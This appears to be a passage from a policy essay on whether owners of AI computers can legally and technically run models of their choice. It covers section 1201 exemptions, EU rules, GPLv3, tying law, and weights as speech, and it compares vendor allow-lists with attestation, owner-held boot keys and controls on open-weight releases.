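A separate law, section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998 to fight piracy, but device firmware is also a copyrighted work, so the section can apply to owners who bypass locks on their own machines. Courts can award \$200 to \$2,500 in damages for each act, and people who do it wilfully and for profit can face criminal penalties.

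The owner of the example machine would not be pirating anything by running Gemma. Whether this matters depends on the court. In a 2004 case about garage-door openers, one federal appeals court required a connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. Another rejected that requirement in the World of Warcraft case. An owner might also argue that the lock controls access only to Gemma, which Google has already given access to. That argument is weaker if the owner has to alter the vendor's firmware.

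Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists the current exemptions, and none of them mentions AI computers. The ones closest to an owner's needs are these:

| Device or purpose | What the exemption allows | Would it cover installing Gemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones and portable all-purpose mobile devices | Jailbreaking, to run or remove software | Probably, as part of an app |
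| Smart televisions, voice assistants, routers | Jailbreaking, to run other software | Probably, on those devices |
| Consumer devices | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair | No, but it might cover restoring a model that a reseller had replaced |
| Medical devices | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair | No |
| Security research | Good-faith testing | Only for the research |

The regulation defines a portable device as one that a person carries or wears and that has an operating system designed mainly for mobile use. This excludes the example machine and most laptops. A smart speaker with a local model would probably count as a voice assistant. Oddly, owners may unlock a speaker but not a workstation, likely because makers of desktop computers have rarely locked them, so nobody needed to ask for permission.

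The exemptions also cover only the act of breaking the lock. Section 1201 separately bans distributing tools for breaking locks, and the Librarian cannot grant exemptions from that ban. An owner may therefore be allowed to unlock a phone even though the person who wrote the unlocking program breaks the law by sharing it.

Exemptions lapse unless somebody petitions to renew them. In its 2024 rule, the U.S. Copyright Office said it could not renew an exemption that let disabled people use alternative video game controllers, because nobody had petitioned, even though it had earlier urged Congress to make the exemption permanent. For phones, EFF requested renewal this time in its *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*.

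The same 2024 rule denied an exemption for research into biased, sexually explicit or infringing output from generative AI. The Office considered only AI systems offered as online services, and found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. That reasoning would not apply to a locked device in a researcher's possession, where the lock would be the main obstacle, so a future petition about such devices might succeed.

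The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) set a deadline of 24 August 2026 for new proposals, and exemptions granted in this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Unless one of the ten classes now under review covers AI computers, their owners cannot expect an exemption before October 2030.

On 28 October 2026 the Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption had survived a court challenge eight weeks earlier. The judgment, reproduced in Law.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), upheld the Librarian's view that repair is likely to be fair use, meaning a use of copyrighted work that needs no permission. The court accepted that repairers use the software to restore broken machines, copy no more than they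 need and do not compete with the software's makers. Manufacturers have since submitted new evidence that they sell servicing software as a separate product. The Office will therefore reconsider the exemption, with comments due between December 2026 and March 2027. The existing permission lasts until October 2027.

The fair-use reasoning for repair would also help an owner who runs Gemma with the vendor's firmware, since that owner uses the firmware for its function and does not sell copies. But a new model may change what the machine does, whereas repair restores its original function, and no court seems to have ruled on whether that difference matters for AI.

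### European rules on locks, platforms and repair

EU law also protects technical locks, but the EU's highest court has limited that protection. In 2014 it ruled in a case Nintendo had brought against a company whose equipment let Nintendo consoles run unofficial software. The court held that the law protects only locks that prevent copyright infringement, and that a lock must not go further than this requires. A lock whose only purpose is to keep Gemma off a machine would have difficulty meeting that standard, because running Gemma infringes nobody's copyright. In 2024 the same court held that software that changed the values a Sony game kept in memory did not infringe copyright in the game's program, because the code stayed the same. Weights are also data that a program reads, so an owner who changes them without touching the vendor's code could reasonably argue that this does not infringe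 copyright in the vendor's program, although the court was not considering AI.

The Digital Markets Act goes further for a few very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers. On designated operating systems, including Apple's iOS, Google's Android and Microsoft's Windows, the gatekeeper must let users install apps and app stores from other companies. It must also give outside developers access to the hardware and software features that its own services use. It may take only strictly necessary and proportionate steps to protect the device. An iPhone owner in Paris can therefore use a store that Apple does not own to install an app that runs Gemma, though Apple still checks the app for basic security. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services the same access to Android features as its own Gemini.

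The Act normally applies to a service only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A small AI computer running its maker's own version of Linux has far fewer. If the same computer ran Windows, the Act would apply, but only to Microsoft's conduct, so the computer's maker could still add its own lock.

Since 31 July 2026, EU repair rules have barred manufacturers of listed products, including phones, tablets and servers, from using hardware or software to obstruct independent repairs without a legitimate reason. As with the US exemptions, repair means making the product work properly again. The rules would therefore help an owner whose original model no longer loads, but not one who wants to replace a working model with a different one.

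### GPLv3's condition on locked devices

Owners may also have rights under the licences of the software inside the machine. TiVo, a maker of television recorders, built its product on Linux and published the code, as the licence required, but the hardware blocked altered versions from running. The Free Software Foundation responded in 2007 with version 3 of the GNU General Public License, GPLv3. Under this licence, anyone who sells a consumer device containing GPLv3 software must give buyers whatever they need, including any keys, to install and run modified versions of it. The seller must also give up any legal power to stop buyers from circumventing a lock to do so.

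If the example machine's runtime had a GPLv3 licence, the vendor could not legally stop the owner from removing the check on weights. Vendors can easily avoid this restriction. The Linux kernel still uses GPLv2, which does not include it, and llama.cpp, probably the best-known runtime for local models, has a permissive licence that lets a vendor lock its copy. Even under GPLv3, the restriction does not apply if nobody, including the vendor, can install a modified version, or if the equipment was made for hospitals or data centres.

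### When the vendor sells the only permitted models

DeepAttest, as described earlier, requires users to buy marked models from the device's maker. Competition law calls this tying. A seller ties two products if it supplies one only to customers who also take the other from it, or who agree not to get the other elsewhere. The usual American test has four parts:

1. **The products are separate.** Customers must want to buy one without the other. Millions of people download models for machines they already own, so this is easy to show.
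2. **The seller makes one depend on the other.** A machine that runs only models bought from its vendor probably meets this condition. A free preinstalled model that the owner can delete does not.
3. **The seller has market power in the first product.** In 1984 the Supreme Court found that a hospital with 30% of local patients had too little. A computer brand with a fifth of the market would probably pass.
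4. **The tie affects a substantial amount of trade in the second product.** This would depend on how much the vendor's customers spend on models.

In a 2001 case about Microsoft's web browser, an appeals court held that judges should weigh the benefits of a tie in platform software before condemning it. In the EU, a tie is illegal only if the vendor is dominant, which is unlikely with less than 40% of the market, and the tie shuts out competitors without a good reason. A vendor would no doubt cite security as its reason. It would then have to explain any decision to allow its own unsafe models while refusing safe ones from competitors.

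The third condition protects most vendors who might want such a lock. NVIDIA has far more market power than these vendors but does not restrict which models its chips run. Owners have one way around this condition, from a 1992 Supreme Court case against Kodak, which had sold photocopiers in a competitive market and then stopped supplying parts to independent repairers. The Court accepted that a company can have market power over customers who already own its machines and cannot cheaply switch. Lower courts have mostly applied this to sellers who changed their policy after the sale. A restriction that the vendor discloses on the box is therefore hard to challenge in the United States, but owners have a better chance against one added by a later update, like Sony's.

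### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from restricting speech. It doesn't bind private companies, so an owner cannot use it against a vendor's lock. If running or publishing a model counts as speech, the amendment could matter a great deal for the mandatory allow-lists discussed earlier.

People who think weights are speech rely on cases about computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. A panel of judges sided with him, but the court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government settled. An article in Lawfare that argues against treating weights as speech notes that other courts still cite the withdrawn opinion, though it has no legal force. In 2000 another appeals court protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.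 A third appeals court agreed in 2001 that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but let the government ban its distribution under section 1201 because the ban targeted what the program did.

Programmers write source code and read each other's, but nobody can read an idea in the 31 billion numbers that make up a model's weights, so weights look more like a machine part than source code does. But language models learn from text and produce text, and one Lawfare article argues that rules on them warrant strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. Another, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about a California bill, calls the First Amendment objection "quite weak".

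In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (28 October 2026), Vagle considers the question unsettled but recommends that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because a court could strike down the whole system if the government ignored the issue. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, requiring the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and go to court promptly to enforce a refusal. A body that certified models would therefore need clear standards and short deadlines, and a three-month assessment would be hard to defend.

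The cases about code concern people who wanted to publish something, so an owner who only runs Gemma at home would have to claim a right to receive information instead. The Supreme Court has recognised such a right, most strongly in a person's own home, but no court seems to have applied it to a model.

### What people would lose under a lock

A lock that blocks altered models would stop researchers from changing models and seeing what happens. Zhang and colleagues had to run altered models to test their own lock, AttestLLM, and a device with that lock would refuse to run them. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, credited academics' statements in the 2024 proceedings that section 1201 had a "chilling effect" on their AI research. CDT (2024), a technology policy group, expects wide benefits from models that anyone can study and adapt, but it argues from the history of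 open-source software and does not measure those benefits.

Small developers would need permission from each vendor. A hobbyist who released five versions of a model a year for machines from ten vendors would need 50 approvals. The closest evidence about the effect on competition comes from 3D printers, some of which accept only their maker's plastic. Michael Weinberg told the Copyright Office that the exemption that lets owners use other materials had brought more of them onto the market. He has repeatedly petitioned for the exemption, and the market might have grown without it, but one would expect the exemption to have this effect.

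The evidence is strongest for owners of abandoned devices. Petitioners told the Copyright Office in 2024 that people jailbreak older devices to keep them working and secure after the maker stops supporting them. Recyclers also reported unlocking donated phones and laptops so that others could use them. AI devices may need jailbreaking sooner than most, because many come from young companies. Humane sold its AI Pin, a wearable assistant, for \$699 in 2024 and switched off the service behind it in February 2025, after which the pin could do almost nothing.

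Embodied, which made a \$799 talking robot for children, Moxie, ran out of money in late 2024. Moxie depended on the company's servers to hold conversations. Before closing, Embodied released software that let owners connect the robot to their own server, and some Moxies still talk because of it. Owners of a device that runs only models on the vendor's allow-list would need similar help from a failing vendor, since nobody else would have the key to approve another model.

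## Can buyers and the public be protected without vendor allow-lists?

An allow-list blocks both a dishonest reseller who swaps the model on the example machine and an owner who installs Gemma. If the device reported the change instead of blocking it, the buyer could discover the swap and the owner could keep Gemma. Reporting does not stop people who install a model to harm others, so third parties need a different kind of protection.

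### Reporting a swapped model

Purism, a small American computer maker, already sells laptops with a start-up check that reports changes without blocking them. The firmware measures itself, and a security chip releases a secret only if the measurement matches the one on record. A USB key holding the same secret flashes green if the secrets match and red if they don't. The owner can continue starting the laptop after a red light. After a deliberate change, the owner records a new measurement and signs the start-up files again with their own key. For customers worried about tampering in transit, Purism sends the USB key separately, paints the laptop's screws with glitter nail varnish, and sends photographs so that the buyer can compare the pattern.

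A similar check on the example machine would have to cover the weights as well:

1. The vendor publishes a signed list of hashes for the factory software and model.
2. When the buyer first switches the machine on, an app on the buyer's phone sends it a random number.
3. The machine's start-up code measures the operating system, the runtime and the weight file. A protected chip signs the results together with the random number.
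4. The phone verifies the signature, compares the measurements with the vendor's list and shows whether this is the factory model.

The phone displays the result because the buyer cannot yet trust the machine's own screen. The random number stops the machine from replaying an old answer. Hashing a 17.5 GB model would take about a minute at the speeds mentioned earlier. If the owner later installs Gemma, the phone reports a different model and the machine keeps working.

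A reseller could make the altered machine forward the phone's request to an unaltered one and return that machine's signed reply. The reply therefore has to identify a particular machine. A sticker on the case is poor proof of which machine the buyer has, because the reseller can replace it. The vendor could at least notice when several buyers register the same machine.

Physical seals are weaker evidence. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of security seal and defeated them all, most within minutes. A seal on the case also would not reveal that a reseller had swapped the model from a USB drive without opening the machine.

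A verified factory reset works even if nobody has noticed a problem. On Google's Chromebook laptops, the user can start a recovery mode that runs from write-protected memory. This mode accepts a system image from a USB drive only if Google has signed the image, then overwrites the disk with it. The buyer of the example machine could do the same with an image from the vendor and install Gemma afterwards. The write-protected memory matters because a reset from the machine's own disk might restore the reseller's altered copy. Like any signature check, a reset does not help against malware added before the image was signed.

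### Keys the owner can replace

Secure Boot on a PC uses a platform key, whose holder controls all the other settings, and a second set of keys that authorise changes to the lists of permitted and forbidden software. Most PCs leave the factory with the maker's platform key and Microsoft's signing keys. An owner can usually take over in four steps:

1. Create new keys and store the private halves somewhere safe.
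2. Delete the maker's platform key in the firmware settings, which makes the machine accept new keys without a signature.
3. Enrol the new keys, with the platform key last, because that closes the opening.
4. Sign the boot loader and kernel with the new key and switch Secure Boot on.

After this, malware cannot replace the boot loader without the owner's private key. However, an owner who deletes Microsoft's keys may end up with a blank screen, because some graphics cards carry start-up code that Microsoft has signed. Many versions of Linux offer an easier method that adds a "machine owner key" alongside the existing ones. The user chooses a password, restarts and types it again before the operating system loads, so malware cannot add a key unnoticed.

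An owner could extend this to models by signing a model such as Gemma and using a runtime that loads only files with the owner's signature. This would still be an allow-list, but the owner, such as a parent or a hospital, would control it. A reseller could enrol their own keys before the sale, so a careful buyer would first restore the factory keys.

Owners have this option partly because of Microsoft's rules for PC makers. In 2012 Microsoft required Windows 8 PCs with Intel-type processors to let owners turn Secure Boot off and enrol their own keys, but it forbade turning it off on tablets with Arm processors. From Windows 10 onwards, it let PC makers decide whether to let owners turn it off.

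### Phones that warn at start-up

Google's Pixel phones show how a device can be locked by default and still let its owner remove the lock. The owner permits unlocking in the settings, then connects the phone to a computer, sends an unlock command and confirms it on the phone. The phone erases all personal data, so a thief cannot use this method to read it. The owner can then install another operating system, such as the privacy-focused GrapheneOS, enrol that system's key and lock the phone again.

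An unlocked Pixel displays an orange warning whenever it starts. If the owner has relocked it with a different key, the warning is yellow and includes a short code identifying the key. The warning comes from start-up code that the new operating system cannot change, so a buyer would see it even if a reseller had replaced everything else. The vendor of the example machine could likewise display "This model did not come from the manufacturer" before the operating system loads. A heart monitor without a screen would have to send the warning to the hospital's network instead.

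Reports about what a device is running can still lead services to block it. GrapheneOS's Auditor app lets one phone check another's system through hardware attestation, and the owner decides what to do with the result. But banking apps often use Google's Play Integrity service, which gives its better ratings only to systems Google has certified. An owner who has installed GrapheneOS and locked the phone properly may therefore lose access to a bank's app. If banks treated unapproved models the same way, owners could still run them but might find it too inconvenient.

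Many phones don't offer the choice at all. Pixels sold by the US carrier Verizon usually cannot be unlocked, and neither can iPhones.

### Android developer verification

Google is now adding a restriction to phones that people already own. In August 2025 it announced that Google-certified Android devices would install apps only from developers whose identity it had verified. Developers must give a legal name, address, email and phone number, and sometimes government identification. They must also register each app and prove that they hold its signing key. An account for unlimited distribution costs \$25. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 20 devices without paying or showing identification.

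Google's timetable applies the rule from 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and in the rest of the world from 2027. After complaints, Google designed an override for people who want apps from unverified developers. The user must:

1. switch on developer mode,
2. confirm that nobody is coaching them,
3. restart the phone and unlock it again,
4. wait a day and confirm with a fingerprint, face or PIN.

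The user can then choose whether the permission lasts for seven days or indefinitely. People can still install any app from a computer by cable.

The day's wait is meant to protect people from criminals who phone them, pretend to be their bank and talk them into installing malware. It gives the victim time to hang up and ask someone. Verification also makes it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name. Google says it found over 50 times more malware from internet sources than in its own store. This comparison does not show how much verification would reduce that malware, since criminals can use stolen identities or pay somebody to register. Google also earns fees from its store, so it benefits if other sources become less convenient.

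F-Droid, a catalogue of free software, objected that it cannot make volunteer developers register with Google and that the rule could end the project. F-Droid, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other organisations signed an open letter against the plan. They objected to the fee, to Google collecting the identities of people who may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and to one company deciding who may write Android software.

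This is an allow-list of developers, so it restricts models much less than the locks described earlier. A phone owner in São Paulo can run Gemma in any verified developer's app that loads it, because Google checks who made the app, not which weights it loads. If the runtime comes from an unregistered hobbyist, the owner has to wait a day to install it or install it over a cable. The override is a sensible compromise for limiting scams, but Google designed it and can change it.

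### Controls on release, hosting and data centres

A start-up warning will not deter a criminal who chose the model. Controls at other points could make dangerous models harder to obtain or run at scale.

A decision not to publish a model's weights applies to every device in the world, including those already sold. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. China seems to be moving toward a similar system. According to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country.

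The United States has done nearly the reverse. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) describes a White House framework from August under which developers voluntarily submit models with leading cyber abilities for testing before release. It covers closed American models but not American open-weight ones, though the government might review those later if their abilities jump. This is odd on safety grounds, because a developer can still correct a closed model after release.

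The one serious weakness of release controls is that a single developer outside the system can publish a dangerous model for everyone. They are still the least restrictive option for the owner of the example machine, because the owner may still run anything that has been published.

Companies that host models can identify customers and cut them off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how the US government tried this kind of control in June. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department later reversed its decision.

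Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model any company could download and run on its own hardware. Z.ai must have trained the model long before, but the episode gave the company a persuasive sales argument. Controls on hosts can take effect within hours, but they give customers a reason to move to models that nobody can switch off.

Legal liability protects buyers and is a gentler way to influence companies. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, so a reseller could be liable for an injury caused by an altered model it installed, as if it had made the machine. The directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, so it would not apply to a hobbyist who publishes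 a model without its safeguards.

Restrictions on large data-centre clusters affect the training of new models and the heaviest use of existing ones. They don't affect home computers, which is good for owners but limits the protection. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. If small models continue to catch up with large ones within about a year, data-centre controls give defenders roughly a year before people can run similarly capable models on home computers.

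### The 2026 debate over Chinese models

The American debate has mostly been about which country the models come from. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. A White House official accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning training its model on the outputs of an American one without permission. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List of restricted companies. Officials also discussed purchasing restrictions and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

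Both articles describe putting a laboratory on the Entity List as effectively blocking American access to its models. This probably overstates the effect, because the list mainly restricts what people may supply to a company. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is already on the list, and Americans can still download its models.

On 24 July NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restrictions, signed by 25 companies (Lichtenberg 2026, in *Fortune*). *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James 2026) reports that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. NVIDIA was the letter's public face, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) credits Microsoft with shepherding it. He counted 235 signatories by early August and noted that Anthropic was not among them.

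*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hosted by Microsoft, accepts that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They also want customers to run models on their own infrastructure and avoid depending on one provider. This reasoning also counts against vendor allow-lists. The signatories include AMD, Dell, Intel, Lenovo and NVIDIA, which make much of the hardware that such lists would need, but they did not promise to keep their devices unlocked.

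Anthropic published its own position on 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are "a public good". Barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, he argued, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed three other measures:

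- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China,
- acting against industrial-scale distillation,
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Amodei added that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part. He also disputed the letter's claim about defenders, arguing that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. This objection is strong for biology but weaker for software, where defenders can sometimes repair a flaw in hours.

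NVIDIA and Anthropic both have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned that stricter scrutiny could protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would have that effect and said it was not his aim.

The debate since then has moved towards promoting American models and limiting government use of Chinese ones. In September, Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not added any more Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List over distillation.

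In a joint report published on 20 November, two House committees compared the Chinese models that American companies use to the Huawei network equipment that Congress funded a \$5 billion programme to replace (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They warned that models are harder to trace, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the committees' 12 recommendations. One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Another would create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would inform buyers without blocking any models.

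These are recommendations, and as of early December 2026 no federal ban prevents a private owner from running a Chinese open-weight model. Such a ban would be very hard to enforce. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, 2026) asks whether anyone could implement one. A model on a home computer need not send out any data, so the government would have to search homes, monitor downloads or require a lock on what the computer can run, which this debate has so far left out.

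China may restrict the supply of open-weight models first. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described draft Chinese export controls as a sign that Beijing might be turning away from open weights. If access were restricted, owners would keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get better ones.

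### Open models on governed hardware

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Gomes tries to combine free access to weights with controls in the hardware. He argues that restricting open models pushes people to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and smuggled chips, where nobody can see how the models are used. He also argues that it makes countries with few AI chips more dependent on countries with many. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs.

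His evidence for this displacement is suggestive. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least \$160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both cases show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows how many people complied, so restrictions may still have reduced total use.

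Gomes proposes three starting rules for AI hardware:

1. **Logging.** Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. **Single instances.** The most capable models run only on approved copies of the software and hardware, so that nobody can duplicate them without permission.
3. **Check-ins.** Chips regularly prove that they comply. A chip that misses a check-in loses some of its abilities but does not shut down.

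Gomes writes that these rules do not restrict how people deploy models. This is true of the first rule, but the second would stop people from copying a model freely, which is the main thing open weights allow. The third makes the chip's full performance depend on somebody else's approval, like the usage licences described earlier. He also lists a defence against serious misuse that limits the computing available for work a chip has not attested. Depending on what counts as attested, that could slow every model outside an approved list.

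The first two rules probably would not apply to the owner of the example machine, because running Gemma involves no training and Gemma is well below the frontier. The third would apply if governments extended the scheme from data centres to home computers. The owner could then run any model, but only while the machine kept reporting to an authority the owner did not choose.

Gomes would guard against this danger by requiring several governments to approve any enforcement, keeping public records of each action, making the rules expire unless renewed, and giving civil society groups a formal role. These safeguards make abuse less likely, but they do not address the objection of an owner who does not want anyone else to hold the key.

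The rules also miss the change that Gomes himself considers most dangerous, the removal of a model's safeguards. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose someone retrains a model with 27 billion parameters on ten examples of 200 tokens and repeats them five times. The total is

$$6 \times 27\times10^{9} \times 10 \times 200 \times 5 \approx 1.6\times10^{15} \text{ operations}$$

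The EU's rough threshold for a general-purpose model is $10^{23}$ operations, about 60 million times as many as this change needs. A home graphics card that performs 50 trillion operations a second would finish the change in about half a minute. Gomes criticises the EU's threshold for missing such small changes, but his own logging rule would miss them too unless he accepts surveillance of almost everything people do with AI at home.

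His proposal makes more sense for data centres, where it could provide useful records of large training runs, but applying it only there would do little about misuse on home computers.

### Who holds the key in each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who holds the key | Buyer with a swapped model | Third parties | Owner who wants Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report-only attestation | Vendor certifies the chip; owner acts on the result | Detects the swap, if the buyer checks | No protection | Free |
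| Verified factory reset | Vendor signs the image; owner decides when to use it | Removes the swapped model | No protection | Free to install it afterwards |
| Replaceable boot keys | Owner, after enrolling them | Prevents later tampering with start-up software | No protection | Free |
| Unlockable phone with a warning | Vendor, then the owner | Warns if somebody has replaced the system | No protection | Free; unlocking erases the phone |
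| Android developer verification | Google | Hinders some malware but does not check models | Little protection | Free, sometimes after a day's wait |
| Tests before release | Developer, under a regulator's rules | May catch unsafe originals, not swaps | Good protection if every country takes part | Free once Google publishes it |
| Duties on hosting companies | Host | Liability may deter resellers | Some protection against misuse of rented computers | Free at home |
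| Data-centre controls | Chip maker, regulator or group of states | No protection | Slows large-scale training and use | Free at home |
| Gomes's three rules | Several governments together | No protection | Records large training runs but misses small changes | Free, with check-ins if home hardware is covered |
| Vendor allow-list | Vendor | Blocks the swapped model | Little protection, because attackers can use other machines | Blocked |
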